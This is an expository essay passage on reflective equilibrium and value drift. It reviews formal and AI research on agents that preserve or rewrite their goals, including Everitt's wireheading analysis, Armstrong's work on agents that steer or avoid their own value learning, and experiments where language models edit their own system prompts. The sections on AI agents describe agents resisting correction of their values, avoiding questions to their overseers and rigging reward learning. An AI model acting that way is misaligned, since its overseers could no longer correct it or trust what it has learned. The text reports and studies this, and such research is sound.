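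A harsher charge against reflective equilibrium is that "anything goes", meaning that a suitable starting point could justify any view. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and ran the model from every possible starting point, which came to 2,186 for each set. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but to only 22 different ones. Reflection therefore eliminated most combinations of views, but it eliminated no single claim, because in all 30 sets every sentence was part of one full equilibrium and its negation was part of another. Only 8 of 30,879 runs, each from a single starting point, led to equilibria that between them affirmed and denied every sentence.

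It is unclear how much of this carries over to actual morality, because the sentences had no content and moral arguments are not random. Freivogel chose the weights because they often produced full equilibria, though he found broadly similar results with some other weights. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) later tested the original model and three variants under a wide range of conditions. They found that the results depended crucially on details such as the number of sentences and the weights, and declined to draw general conclusions about how well the variants perform.

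### Can several equilibria be justified?

Thomas Kelly defended some kinds of polarisation as reasonable, but he and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify a moral view. They argued that even if one person would always reach the same equilibrium from a given starting point, people with different starting points could follow the method flawlessly and end up with radically different views. A good method, in their view, should bring rational inquirers together over time. They also pointed out that a person might calmly and confidently judge that killing at random is a duty, and Rawls's conditions would allow this judgment as a starting point. They suggested starting only from judgments that a person is already justified in holding.

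Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, reply that such critics focus too much on the starting judgments and overlook the holistic and social side of the method. They think it works better to assess doubtful commitments during the process than to exclude them beforehand. This is reasonable when a person has other commitments strong enough to expose a bad one. If most of her views support random killing, further adjustment may only make those views more coherent.

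Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson trace the problem to the process of adjustment. Even from a single starting point, a person may reach different equilibria depending on the order in which she makes her adjustments, or on how she resolves a conflict that has more than one solution. Freivogel's simulations support the worry about conflicts, since ties led to several equilibria in 23% of the set-ups that reached any. They do not test the effect of order, because his agents consider every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at each step, whereas people usually change one belief at a time.

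T. M. Scanlon accepts that there may be several equilibria and denies that this is a defect. If two people reach different views, each should look for where they diverged. They may have started with different judgments, or one may have overlooked a principle the other considered. They should then ask who made the better decision there, and revise their views if necessary. If they find no fault on either side, Scanlon concludes that both views are justified. He regards this as pluralism, not relativism, because it can be an objective fact that two views are equally well supported.

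Retracing one's steps is useful, but Anna has to judge the old decision with the beliefs she has now. After adopting the suffering principle, she would probably think she was right to give up her objection to painless killing, because that objection conflicts with the principle. Her friend would approve of the opposite decision for a similar reason. Each could miss a mistake that someone who had not yet chosen would have noticed. Under pluralism, Anna may be justified in holding her view, but she cannot treat her equilibrium as a sign that other careful people would agree with her.

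The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone in wide reflective equilibrium can use psychological research on accidental effects of order to compensate for them. She would still need to know which way the order had pushed her, and when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to reflect on trolley cases, the reflection did not reduce the effect.

### Too conservative or too ready to change?

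Peter Singer and Richard Brandt objected instead that reflective equilibrium changes beliefs too little. A prejudiced person could make her prejudices consistent and call the result justified. Freivogel tested this objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of principles that generates the agent's initial commitments and then fits her commitments to those principles exactly. The other leaves her commitments alone if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random.

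Freivogel ran 11,250 set-ups and measured how far agents moved from their initial commitments, how often inconsistencies survived, and how simple the resulting theories were. Whether the model did better than the conservative procedures depended on the weights, and it generally did well when account and systematicity had large weights. He concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative as long as people take theoretical virtues seriously.

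His test counts movement away from the initial commitments as a success, which makes sense if they are prejudices. For someone worried about value drift, the same movement may be the problem. The weights that let a bigot reason her way out of bigotry would also let a kind person give up sound judgments for a tidy theory. The model scores only how well a person's commitments fit together and how far they have moved, so it cannot distinguish the two people. Giving more weight to faithfulness would protect the bigot's prejudices as well as the kind person's judgments.

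### Ten agents who take one case at a time

Beisbart and colleagues give their agents all the relevant sentences at once. Philosophers, however, tend to meet new examples while they are still revising their principles, and *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models reflection this way. A case is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features. An agent's rule consists of a central example and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features on which a case may differ from the example and still fit the rule. The agent considers cases one by one and accepts or rejects each.

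She has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some cases. If an intuition conflicts with her rule, she can change the central example or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. She never reconsiders a case she has accepted or rejected, and she may not change her rule in a way that would reclassify it.

For example, suppose two agents both use YYYN as their central example and accept anything that differs from it in at most one of four features. Both have the intuition that they should accept NYYY, which differs in two. One changes her central example to NYYN and the other changes hers to YYYY. Each has altered only one feature, and both rules now cover NYYY, but the rules disagree about 6 of the 16 possible cases. If the next case is YYYY, and neither has an intuition about it, the first agent will reject it and the second will accept it. Since neither can reverse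 her verdict, they can never reach the same equilibrium.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten agents who did not talk to each other. Unless the agents had a great deal in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria. Groups whose agents began with different rules always agreed less on average than groups whose agents began with the same rule. More intuitions led to more disagreement, because agents could respond differently to each conflict between an intuition and a rule. Agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance ended up closer together than those who mostly changed their central example, though some became so strict that they accepted no cases.

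The groups did best when the agents had the same starting rule, way of handling conflicts, ranking of features by importance, number of intuitions and order of cases, but even then they did not always agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried giving the agents intuitions that clustered around one key feature, as they might if people were responding to a real moral distinction. This helped when 2% of the cases came with an intuition, but not when the share was much above 10%.

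Kelly and McGrath had blamed failures to converge on different starting points. These results suggest that the process can also be responsible, as Bonevac and McPherson suspected. But the model probably overstates how permanent the resulting disagreements are. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say they chose their simplifications to make equilibrium easier to reach. Forbidding agents to reopen old cases ensures that each of them finishes, but, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge, it also prevents agents who have diverged from coming back into agreement. If agents could reconsider freely, they might agree more often, or they might never settle on anything.

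They expect that agents who told each other their rules and verdicts would agree sooner, but they have not tested this. In courts, for example, judges who follow precedent have to fit their rulings to earlier decisions, including those of other judges, so their views stay closer together than if each had worked alone. The rule they all follow may still depend on which case reached the court first.

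## Agents that can rewrite or steer their own values

The simulated agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model revised their rules one case at a time and never considered where the revisions would lead. A more capable agent might foresee that an argument would change its mind, or that new code would change its values, and decide in advance whether to let this happen. Researchers have begun to offer language models such choices, but most of the theory concerns idealised agents whose behaviour follows from their definitions.

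### The argument for goal preservation

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. Suppose a program's only goal is to keep hens healthy, and it considers replacing this goal with collecting stamps. The new version would satisfy its own goal by collecting stamps, but nobody would look after the hens. The program judges both futures by its current goal, so it keeps that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this tendency "goal-content integrity".

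The argument does not require the program to value its own goal. The program's goal is healthy hens, and keeping that goal is useful because a future self that shares it will work toward it. The program should therefore give up the goal if doing so would help the hens more. For example, if a rich stamp dealer credibly promised to house a million hens as soon as the program changed its goal to collecting stamps, it should accept.

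Hibbard (2012) turned the argument into a proof in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At each step, his agent chooses both what to do and which *policy* to use next. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. The agent's *utility function* gives each history a score from 0 to 1, and the agent maximises the expected discounted total of these scores. It discounts each score by multiplying it by a factor γ, which is less than 1, once for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a score of 1 is worth 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away.

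If an agent's present policy always picks the best combination of action and next policy, the agent cannot raise its expected total by switching to another policy. To give a higher expected total, the other policy would have to pick a better combination after at least one observation, but the present policy already picks the best one after every observation.

The proof requires γ to stay constant. It also assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program. This excludes the stamp dealer, who would have to check the program's goal before paying. Hibbard also stipulates that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, because otherwise the change would not be worth the effort.

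The agent can still learn facts. Hibbard treats better prediction as part of how the agent already works, not as a modification. An argument about hens could change what such an agent does, but only by giving it information about the world, as opening the yellow box does. If its utility function ignores hens, no argument will make it care about them.

### Judging the future by present or future values

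In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked which agents would preserve their goals. They compared three ways an agent could evaluate a change to itself.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, and predicts that it will go on following its present policy whatever it does to itself.
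- A *realistic* agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that it will follow whatever policy it has by then.

Let u_t be the agent's utility function at step t, and h_k the history up to and including step k. The hedonistic agent maximises the expected sum of γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k) over all steps k from t onwards. The other two maximise the expected sum of γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) over the same steps. They differ only in the predictions they use to calculate that sum.

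Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose also that good play scores an average of 0.5 per step under the original utility function, and that the careless play that would follow the change scores 0.1. A constant score from the next step onwards is worth ten times that score in total, so the three agents evaluate the options as follows.

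| Agent | Keep the old function | Install the new one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps the old one |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these differences hold in general. It is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to make itself satisfied with everything, and in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to enjoy this. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent may rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but every policy it actually uses is as good by its original utility function as the one it started with. Hibbard had needed a rule that stopped the agent from changing when two options tied, but Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent is safe however it breaks ties.

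An agent needs more than intelligence to guarantee that it keeps its goals. It must also predict what a change would do to it and judge the result by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification does, which makes the prediction easy. Their theorem also does not rule out a chess-playing agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, because that changes what the agent observes, not its utility function.

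Preserving an agent's values can cause problems even when it works. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will have reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. Its values stay unchanged and its earlier self would approve of them, but this would also be true if it had started with terrible values.

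### Small errors that grow

Perfect choices are unrealistic in any complicated environment. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents with one of four flaws: they choose slightly worse than the best available option, have a slightly wrong utility function, predict the world slightly wrongly, or discount the future too heavily. They calculated the most value each agent could lose from step t onwards.

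The table gives their bounds for three of these imperfections, with examples using γ = 0.9 and an error ε of 0.01. In these examples, the most any agent could obtain is 10.

| Imperfection | Largest loss from step t onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are worse than the best by up to ε | ε/γ^(t−1), but at most 1/(1−γ) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45 |
| Utility function is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 at any step |
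| Predictions are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | about 1.65 at any step |

Only poor decisions can do more damage as time passes. Suppose an agent can choose at each step between an action that scores 1 and an action that scores 0. The agent and its successors pick the good action for 66 steps, then every successor from step 67 onwards picks the worthless one. The loss is the full 10 at step 67, but with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, it is only 10 × 0.9^66, or just under 0.01, as seen from step 1. The first agent therefore stayed within its allowed error when it set the whole series going.

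The general bound follows from the same reasoning. A loss of δ at step t counts as γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1, which cannot exceed ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). This limit holds only on average over what the agent might observe. The loss in a single case can be much larger, since an agent might adopt a successor that behaves well except after one very rare observation.

Tětek and colleagues suggest that value drift can occur even if the error is bounded at every step. This is true if we measure every error from the first step, which makes later losses look small. The second agent in the series already loses slightly more than 0.01 when its loss is measured from its own position. The decline could not happen if every successor lost no more than 0.01 by the original utility function, measured from the moment it acted. For this reason, an agent that cannot modify itself and has the same limit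 on its errors in every situation is safe.

Later deterioration would not matter to an agent that truly did not care about the distant future. But its designers may care about that future, and may have added a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. The more heavily the agent discounts the future, the faster it can deteriorate.

The other three imperfections do not get worse, because an agent that optimises perfectly with slightly wrong knowledge has no reason to make a change it thinks would make it worse. But the losses can be large from the start. Suppose the correct discount factor γ is 0.99 and an impatient agent uses 0.9. It will prefer seven good steps followed by nothing, which it values at 5.2, to seven empty steps followed by good ones for ever, which it values at 4.8. With γ at 0.99, these options are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

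Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and do not claim that a typical agent would perform this badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. They measure their agents against the original utility function throughout, but a more familiar kind of drift begins when each successor judges by a standard that earlier changes have already altered.

### Gandhi and the pills

In *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*, a reprint of his LessWrong post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) imagines a Gandhi who would refuse any amount of money to take a pill that made him a murderer. Somebody then offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity. More offers follow, and he considers the next one with his reluctance already slightly reduced.

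Suppose each pill gives a benefit of 1, and the k-th pill does harm of 0.02k. After k − 1 pills, the agent gives harm only 1 − 0.01(k − 1) times its original weight. It considers each pill when it is offered, without thinking about later ones.

| Pill | Harm by the first agent's standard | Weight the agent now gives harm | Harm as the agent now counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
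| 25th | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 50th | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 75th | 1.50 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 100th | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The agent never rates a pill's harm above 0.51, so it accepts all 100. By the first agent's standard, the pills bring in 100 and cause 101 in harm, for a total of −1. Stopping at 50 pills would have brought in 50 and caused 25.5 in harm, for a total of 24.5, the most the first agent could have gained.

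Planning to stop at 50 pills would not be enough. After 25, the agent would rather stop at 66. After 40 it would rather stop at 83, and after 50 it would willingly take all the rest.

An agent that is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense can foresee this. It knows that after nine pills, taking the remaining 91 would still look like a small loss, but after ten, taking the remaining 90 would look worthwhile even as a package. It therefore refuses the tenth pill, because taking it would lead to taking all the others. By the first agent's standard, it ends with 8.1, so it avoids the worst outcome but misses two thirds of the possible gain.

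Alexander's remedy is to commit in advance to a fixed stopping point. In this example, the first agent could leave a deposit with a friend, who would keep it if the agent took a 51st pill. After 50 pills, the agent will value the remaining 50 at 12.25 altogether, so any larger deposit will stop it.

He compares the pills to an evening spent on the computer game *Civilization*. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, and at ten past he wants ten more, because he always cares most about the next few minutes. Each delay seems trivial, and he ends up playing until sunrise. So he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight. He calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on options that stand out. A round number helps because no later time stands out in the same way. If he plays past midnight, he has no reason to expect to stop at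 ten past, so he can treat the choice as one between stopping at midnight and playing all night.

The comparison with the pills is imperfect because Alexander, at midnight, still dreads losing a whole night's sleep, and this dread makes him keep to his limit. An agent that has taken 50 pills no longer minds the prospect of 50 more, so telling itself that the choice is between 50 and 100 will not stop it. If the agent relies only on its own later judgment, it has to set its limit at nine pills or fewer. To stop at 50, it needs the deposit or other outside help.

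A series of arguments could change someone in the same way, each making her care a little less about hens. But an argument, unlike a pill, may also give her a good reason to care less. The calculation depends on the first agent's standard being the right measure, and people dispute whether an earlier standard deserves that authority.

### When an agent can choose its moral evidence

Fixed goals suit an agent whose goals are right from the start. Because human values are hard to write down, some researchers have proposed agents that start out unsure of their values and learn them from people. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) points out that such an agent already has some values while it is learning others, and that these may give it a reason to influence what it learns, which he calls *motivated value selection*. The agent could ask people who are likely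 to agree with it, ask them when they are tired, use leading questions, or present a trolley problem in whichever version produces the answer it prefers.

Armstrong's example, taken from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, is an agent that thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to produce. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gets one unit of utility per cake if cake is right, or one per death if death is right. It can also ask its programmer, whose answer will settle the question.

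Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present mixture of values. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake a cake, which it now values at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, so it prefers not to ask. The mistake is valuing the cake at only 0.5 when the agent has learned that cake is right. If it uses the values it would have after the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it prefers asking to the 1.5 it gets by not asking.

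This correction fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1. If it stays silent, it remains officially undecided and can still cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have been eager to ask, and would even have given something up to do so.

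The second failure arises because the agent expects its moral beliefs to shift in a particular direction but has not yet shifted them. A person who reasons well cannot be in this position with factual beliefs, as the example of Haley and the incomplete words showed. Armstrong proposes a similar rule for values, called *conservation of expected ethics*. For every candidate utility function and every action, the probability the agent now gives that function must equal the probability it expects, on average, to give it after the action. For example, an agent that is sure the programmer will say "cake" must already be sure that cake is right.

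Even this rule is not quite enough. Suppose the agent doesn't know which option is easy but will find out before acting, and a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one. The news will leave its probabilities for cake and death at 0.5 each, so the agent obeys the rule. But its expected utility will fall from 1.5 to 1, because it will produce one unit of the hard option instead of three of the easy one. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any further fact, such as that cake is hard. He admits he does not know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, which may be too strict to be useful.

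He offers a cruder remedy that compensates the agent for the change. Suppose a signal will switch its utility function from u to v. Afterwards, the agent maximises

v − E(v if the switch happens) + E(u if the switch fails)

where E stands for an expected value. For example, the agent might expect 10 from pursuing u and 4 from pursuing v. After the switch, it receives whatever v gives, minus 4, plus 10, so it again expects 10. It gains nothing by blocking the signal or by bringing it about. To give "if the switch fails" a definite meaning, Armstrong sends the signal through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

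The resulting agent pursues only u until the switch and only v afterwards, so it makes no provision for values it knows it will soon have. If somebody is going to switch it from making tables to growing trees, it will cut down every sapling beforehand to make one more table. It also has no incentive to learn. Armstrong notes that it may neglect the machinery that updates its values, or build other agents without it.

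### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong later worked with colleagues at the AI company DeepMind on conditions that would prevent this kind of manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn what to value while already acting on what they have learned. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer settles the matter for the child. Succeeding in the career they want is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker but only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

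A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the world determines what the agent should value and the agent's actions can only help it find out. Formally, a rule must give each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | μ) in each possible environment μ. After a history h, the agent's probability for R must equal the sum of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h) over all environments. A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent learns is the same on average whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold.

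| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

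If the child knows what each parent will say, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. The child may even give up some reward to get the preferred answer. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career turns out to be right. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet accepting this loss is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, whereas any riggable process leads to one if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

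The outcome of an unriggable process can still depend on the order of events. If the parents answer independently and happen to disagree, a child who plans to speak to both will follow whichever parent speaks first. The child cannot predict which order favours banking, and so cannot rig the result by choosing an order, but the order still determines the career. Under an uninfluenceable process, the two answers would be evidence about something that neither of them determines, so the child would reach the same conclusion in either order.

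An agent can also exploit an unriggable process. In one example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white and aims for white to win, or plays black and aims for black to win. Before the toss, it can swap the aims but not the colours, so that it will aim for its opponent to win. Each aim is equally likely whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Armstrong's earlier rule, in the strict version that holds given any fact, would forbid the swap because, given that the coin lands heads, it changes the agent's aim with certainty.

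Armstrong and colleagues suggest removing the agent's influence over its values by defining them by what would have happened without it. If the designers say "maximise the reward that we will write in this envelope in an hour", the agent can write in the envelope itself. It learns nothing from its own note about what the designers would have written if they instead say "maximise the reward that we would have written if we had not turned you on".

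They tested this on a simulated robot in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father close by and the mother further away. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The ordinary robot took its values from the first parent it visited, and stayed undecided if it visited neither. The counterfactual robot used what the mother would have told it if it had walked straight to her, and the researchers treated her answer as correct. The table compares the policies the two robots learned, scored by the mother's answer.

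| Parents' answers | What the ordinary robot did | Its true score | Counterfactual robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Visited nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary robot wasted four steps on a question whose answer it could already predict, because only hearing the answer would change its values. In the second, it avoided a question for the same reason. While it was undecided, it could credit itself with half the value of the money, and it estimated its own score at 4.9. A person behaves in much the same way if she suspects that a book about hens would make her give up eggs and leaves it unread so that she can keep calling herself undecided.

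The robot's designers could state the correct answer because they had decided that the mother was always right. For real moral questions, someone would have to specify in advance what makes an answer correct. Even "asking a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent" that a machine can apply. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to keep correcting an agent cannot also guarantee that it will not steer their corrections.

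An agent may still learn the wrong values from an uninfluenceable process. If an agent is certain from the outset that it should maximise smiling, its learning process is trivially uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does can change that belief. Yet the agent would have a reason to drug people to make them smile.

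## Language models that revise their own values

Armstrong's simulated robots had reward functions that their designers could read. A language model has no such part, so researchers have to infer its values from what it writes and does. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called *weights*, which developers set by training.

A model's apparent values can change in three ways. Someone, possibly the model itself, can edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Text can also build up in the *context*, which is everything the model can read as it writes, including the conversation so far, and further training can alter the weights. The first two changes leave the weights alone, so deleting the new text restores the original model. A change in the weights lasts until someone trains the model again.

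### Models that write their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and adopted or rejected it. It could also declare that it needed no more changes. In some runs the model had no set goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in others it was asked to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model had three runs under each directive, for 54 in total, and most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

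Stroganov later checked a sample of the changes from the runs about improvement. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. Then, under the old prompt, it picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected | New answer better | Old answer better | No settled choice |
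|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the directive, though the directive also mattered. Grok-4 stopped in all six runs where the task did not include the word "better", but in none of the three where it did.

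The check roughly tests whether the earlier self would approve of the changes. GPT-5.1 had adopted all of them, but when it could not tell which answer was old and which was new, it preferred the old one more than twice as often. The numbers are small, and each comparison used only one answer from each side. GPT-4o's result is also ambiguous. All 20 of its choices changed with the order of the answers, which could mean that its revisions made no difference or that it is a poor judge that mostly goes by position.

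Other evidence suggests that GPT-4o's revisions were empty. Stroganov let one of its runs continue to version 101. Between versions 49 and 50, the model changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a "remarkable evolution".

Gemini-3 Pro returned to identities it had already rejected. In one run about happiness, it called itself the Weaver, then decided that a tapestry is dead because it cannot grow, and became the Gardener. It later dropped the Gardener as too burdened with responsibility, but it returned to the Weaver twice and became the Gardener next each time. Each version treated its own change as progress. This cycling violates termination, one of the two conditions in Newman's lemma, and stopping at 20 versions only hides the problem.

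Across 631 notes and explanations from the runs about improvement, Stroganov found none that considered whether an apparent gain might be due to chance. This finding concerns the standard the models used to judge their changes to prompts, not one for judging moral arguments, and the study did not test whether that standard shifted as the prompts changed.

### What can a self-description show?

Judging by the first and last prompts, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model. No model wrote that it valued deception, manipulation or power. But the wording was less stable. Stroganov searched every version for words about honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one of these groups of words disappeared. The claim that core values survived more than a hundred revisions is based only on the single long run of GPT-4o.

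A model that removes mention of a value from its prompt may still hold that value. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 371 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The short prompt no longer mentioned helping anyone, but the model tried it in more than 15 situations and found it no worse than a 50-word version. Training had already made the model helpful, and the new prompt did not undo that.

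A word's survival is weak evidence that a value can withstand self-modification. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-editing, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The models were probably expressing dispositions they had acquired in training. Because their weights stayed fixed, the same dispositions were present at every revision. An agent that rewrote its weights would not have this fixed source.

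Models can also make simple mistakes about themselves. In one test conversation, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 complained that its prompt used the word "sycophancy" several times, then admitted that the word was not there when the tester pointed this out. The students who disliked a cold lecturer and blamed his accent made a similar mistake. A model's account of its values may be true, but researchers can confirm it only by observing the model's choices.

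### Opposite instructions that grew closer

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, examined what agents produced. They gave a coding agent, based on Claude Opus 5, a short statement about how to work. In the "openness" statement, they asked it to prefer bold changes to safe ones, and in the "conservation" statement, they asked it to reuse proven approaches. Two other statements came from the same psychological theory of human values. One control group received no values, and another received an irrelevant text of similar length. The agent then improved a program over 15 sessions, with ten separate runs for each statement.

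On one task, drawing a polygon under constraints, the statements affected both the method and the score. All the openness agents ended with programs that could search irregular shapes, while all the conservation agents kept to a simpler column-by-column method. Liang and colleagues then repeated the task with agents that could edit their statements in every session.

| Starting statement | Average score with a fixed statement | Average score with an editable one |
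|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

In both versions, openness had the highest average of the six groups and conservation had the lowest, but the gap between them shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. The other four groups did not change detectably.

The scores of agents with opposite starting points converged, which might suggest that reflection is confluent, but nobody measured whether their statements converged too. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that the edited statements had grown to several times their original length and mostly concerned the task. The agents may have buried the original statement under practical advice about polygons without reconsidering whether boldness is better than caution. The experiment with editable statements also covered only this task.

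The agents used these statements to choose among possible changes to a program, so the statements work more like a standard of judgment than like values. Omohundro's argument predicts that an agent will protect its goal but revise a method that serves the goal badly. The conservation agents fit this prediction if their goal was a high score. The openness agents fit it less well because they edited a statement that was already working and did worse as a result.

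### Changed verdicts after debate and reading

A model's answers may change as text accumulates in its context, even if its instructions stay the same. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a debate, an attempt at persuasion, or a period of reading or research. The debates covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that some models considered safe to help with and others did not. They recorded which of two opposing statements each model chose. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism.

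| Model | Stated answers that shifted after a debate | Actions that shifted after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4's stated opinions were fairly steady, but its actions shifted about as often as GPT-5's. When a model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, most of the change in stated answers came in the early rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation grew longer.

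Reading had a smaller effect. Six models read political and historical texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control. Between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok-4) of stated answers shifted, generally towards the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues then masked up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question, but this did not consistently reduce the shifts. If the models had been weighing arguments about gun control, masking the sentences about guns should have mattered more. The result looks more like a halo effect, in which a text's general tone affects answers on issues it hardly discusses. However, the method for finding relevant sentences was crude and may have missed indirect arguments.

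These are changes in verdicts and single choices. Geng and colleagues asked their questions immediately afterwards, so the results do not show how long the changes last. The models also did not assess any new arguments. One could test confluence by giving two copies of a model the same texts in opposite orders and comparing their final answers.

Comparing answers before and after can also overstate the effect of argument because, as in Rehren's study of moral dilemmas, some answers would have changed anyway. In Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), the small model GPT-4.1 nano changed its position on a controversial claim, and kept the new position, in 51.5% of trials without any persuasive tactic. Five persuasive tactics raised this to between 63% and 69%. Larger models may well be steadier, but the whole figure for GPT-5 should not be attributed to argument.

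### Does persuasion carry over into other tasks?

Jeong and colleagues mainly asked whether persuasion on one subject affects how an agent later handles another. For example, they might argue with the agent about climate geoengineering and then ask it to research ways to quit smoking. Other runs began with a neutral conversation of the same structure, or with no conversation.

| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
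|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on web research | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Seconds spent on a coding task | 21 | 51 | 25 |

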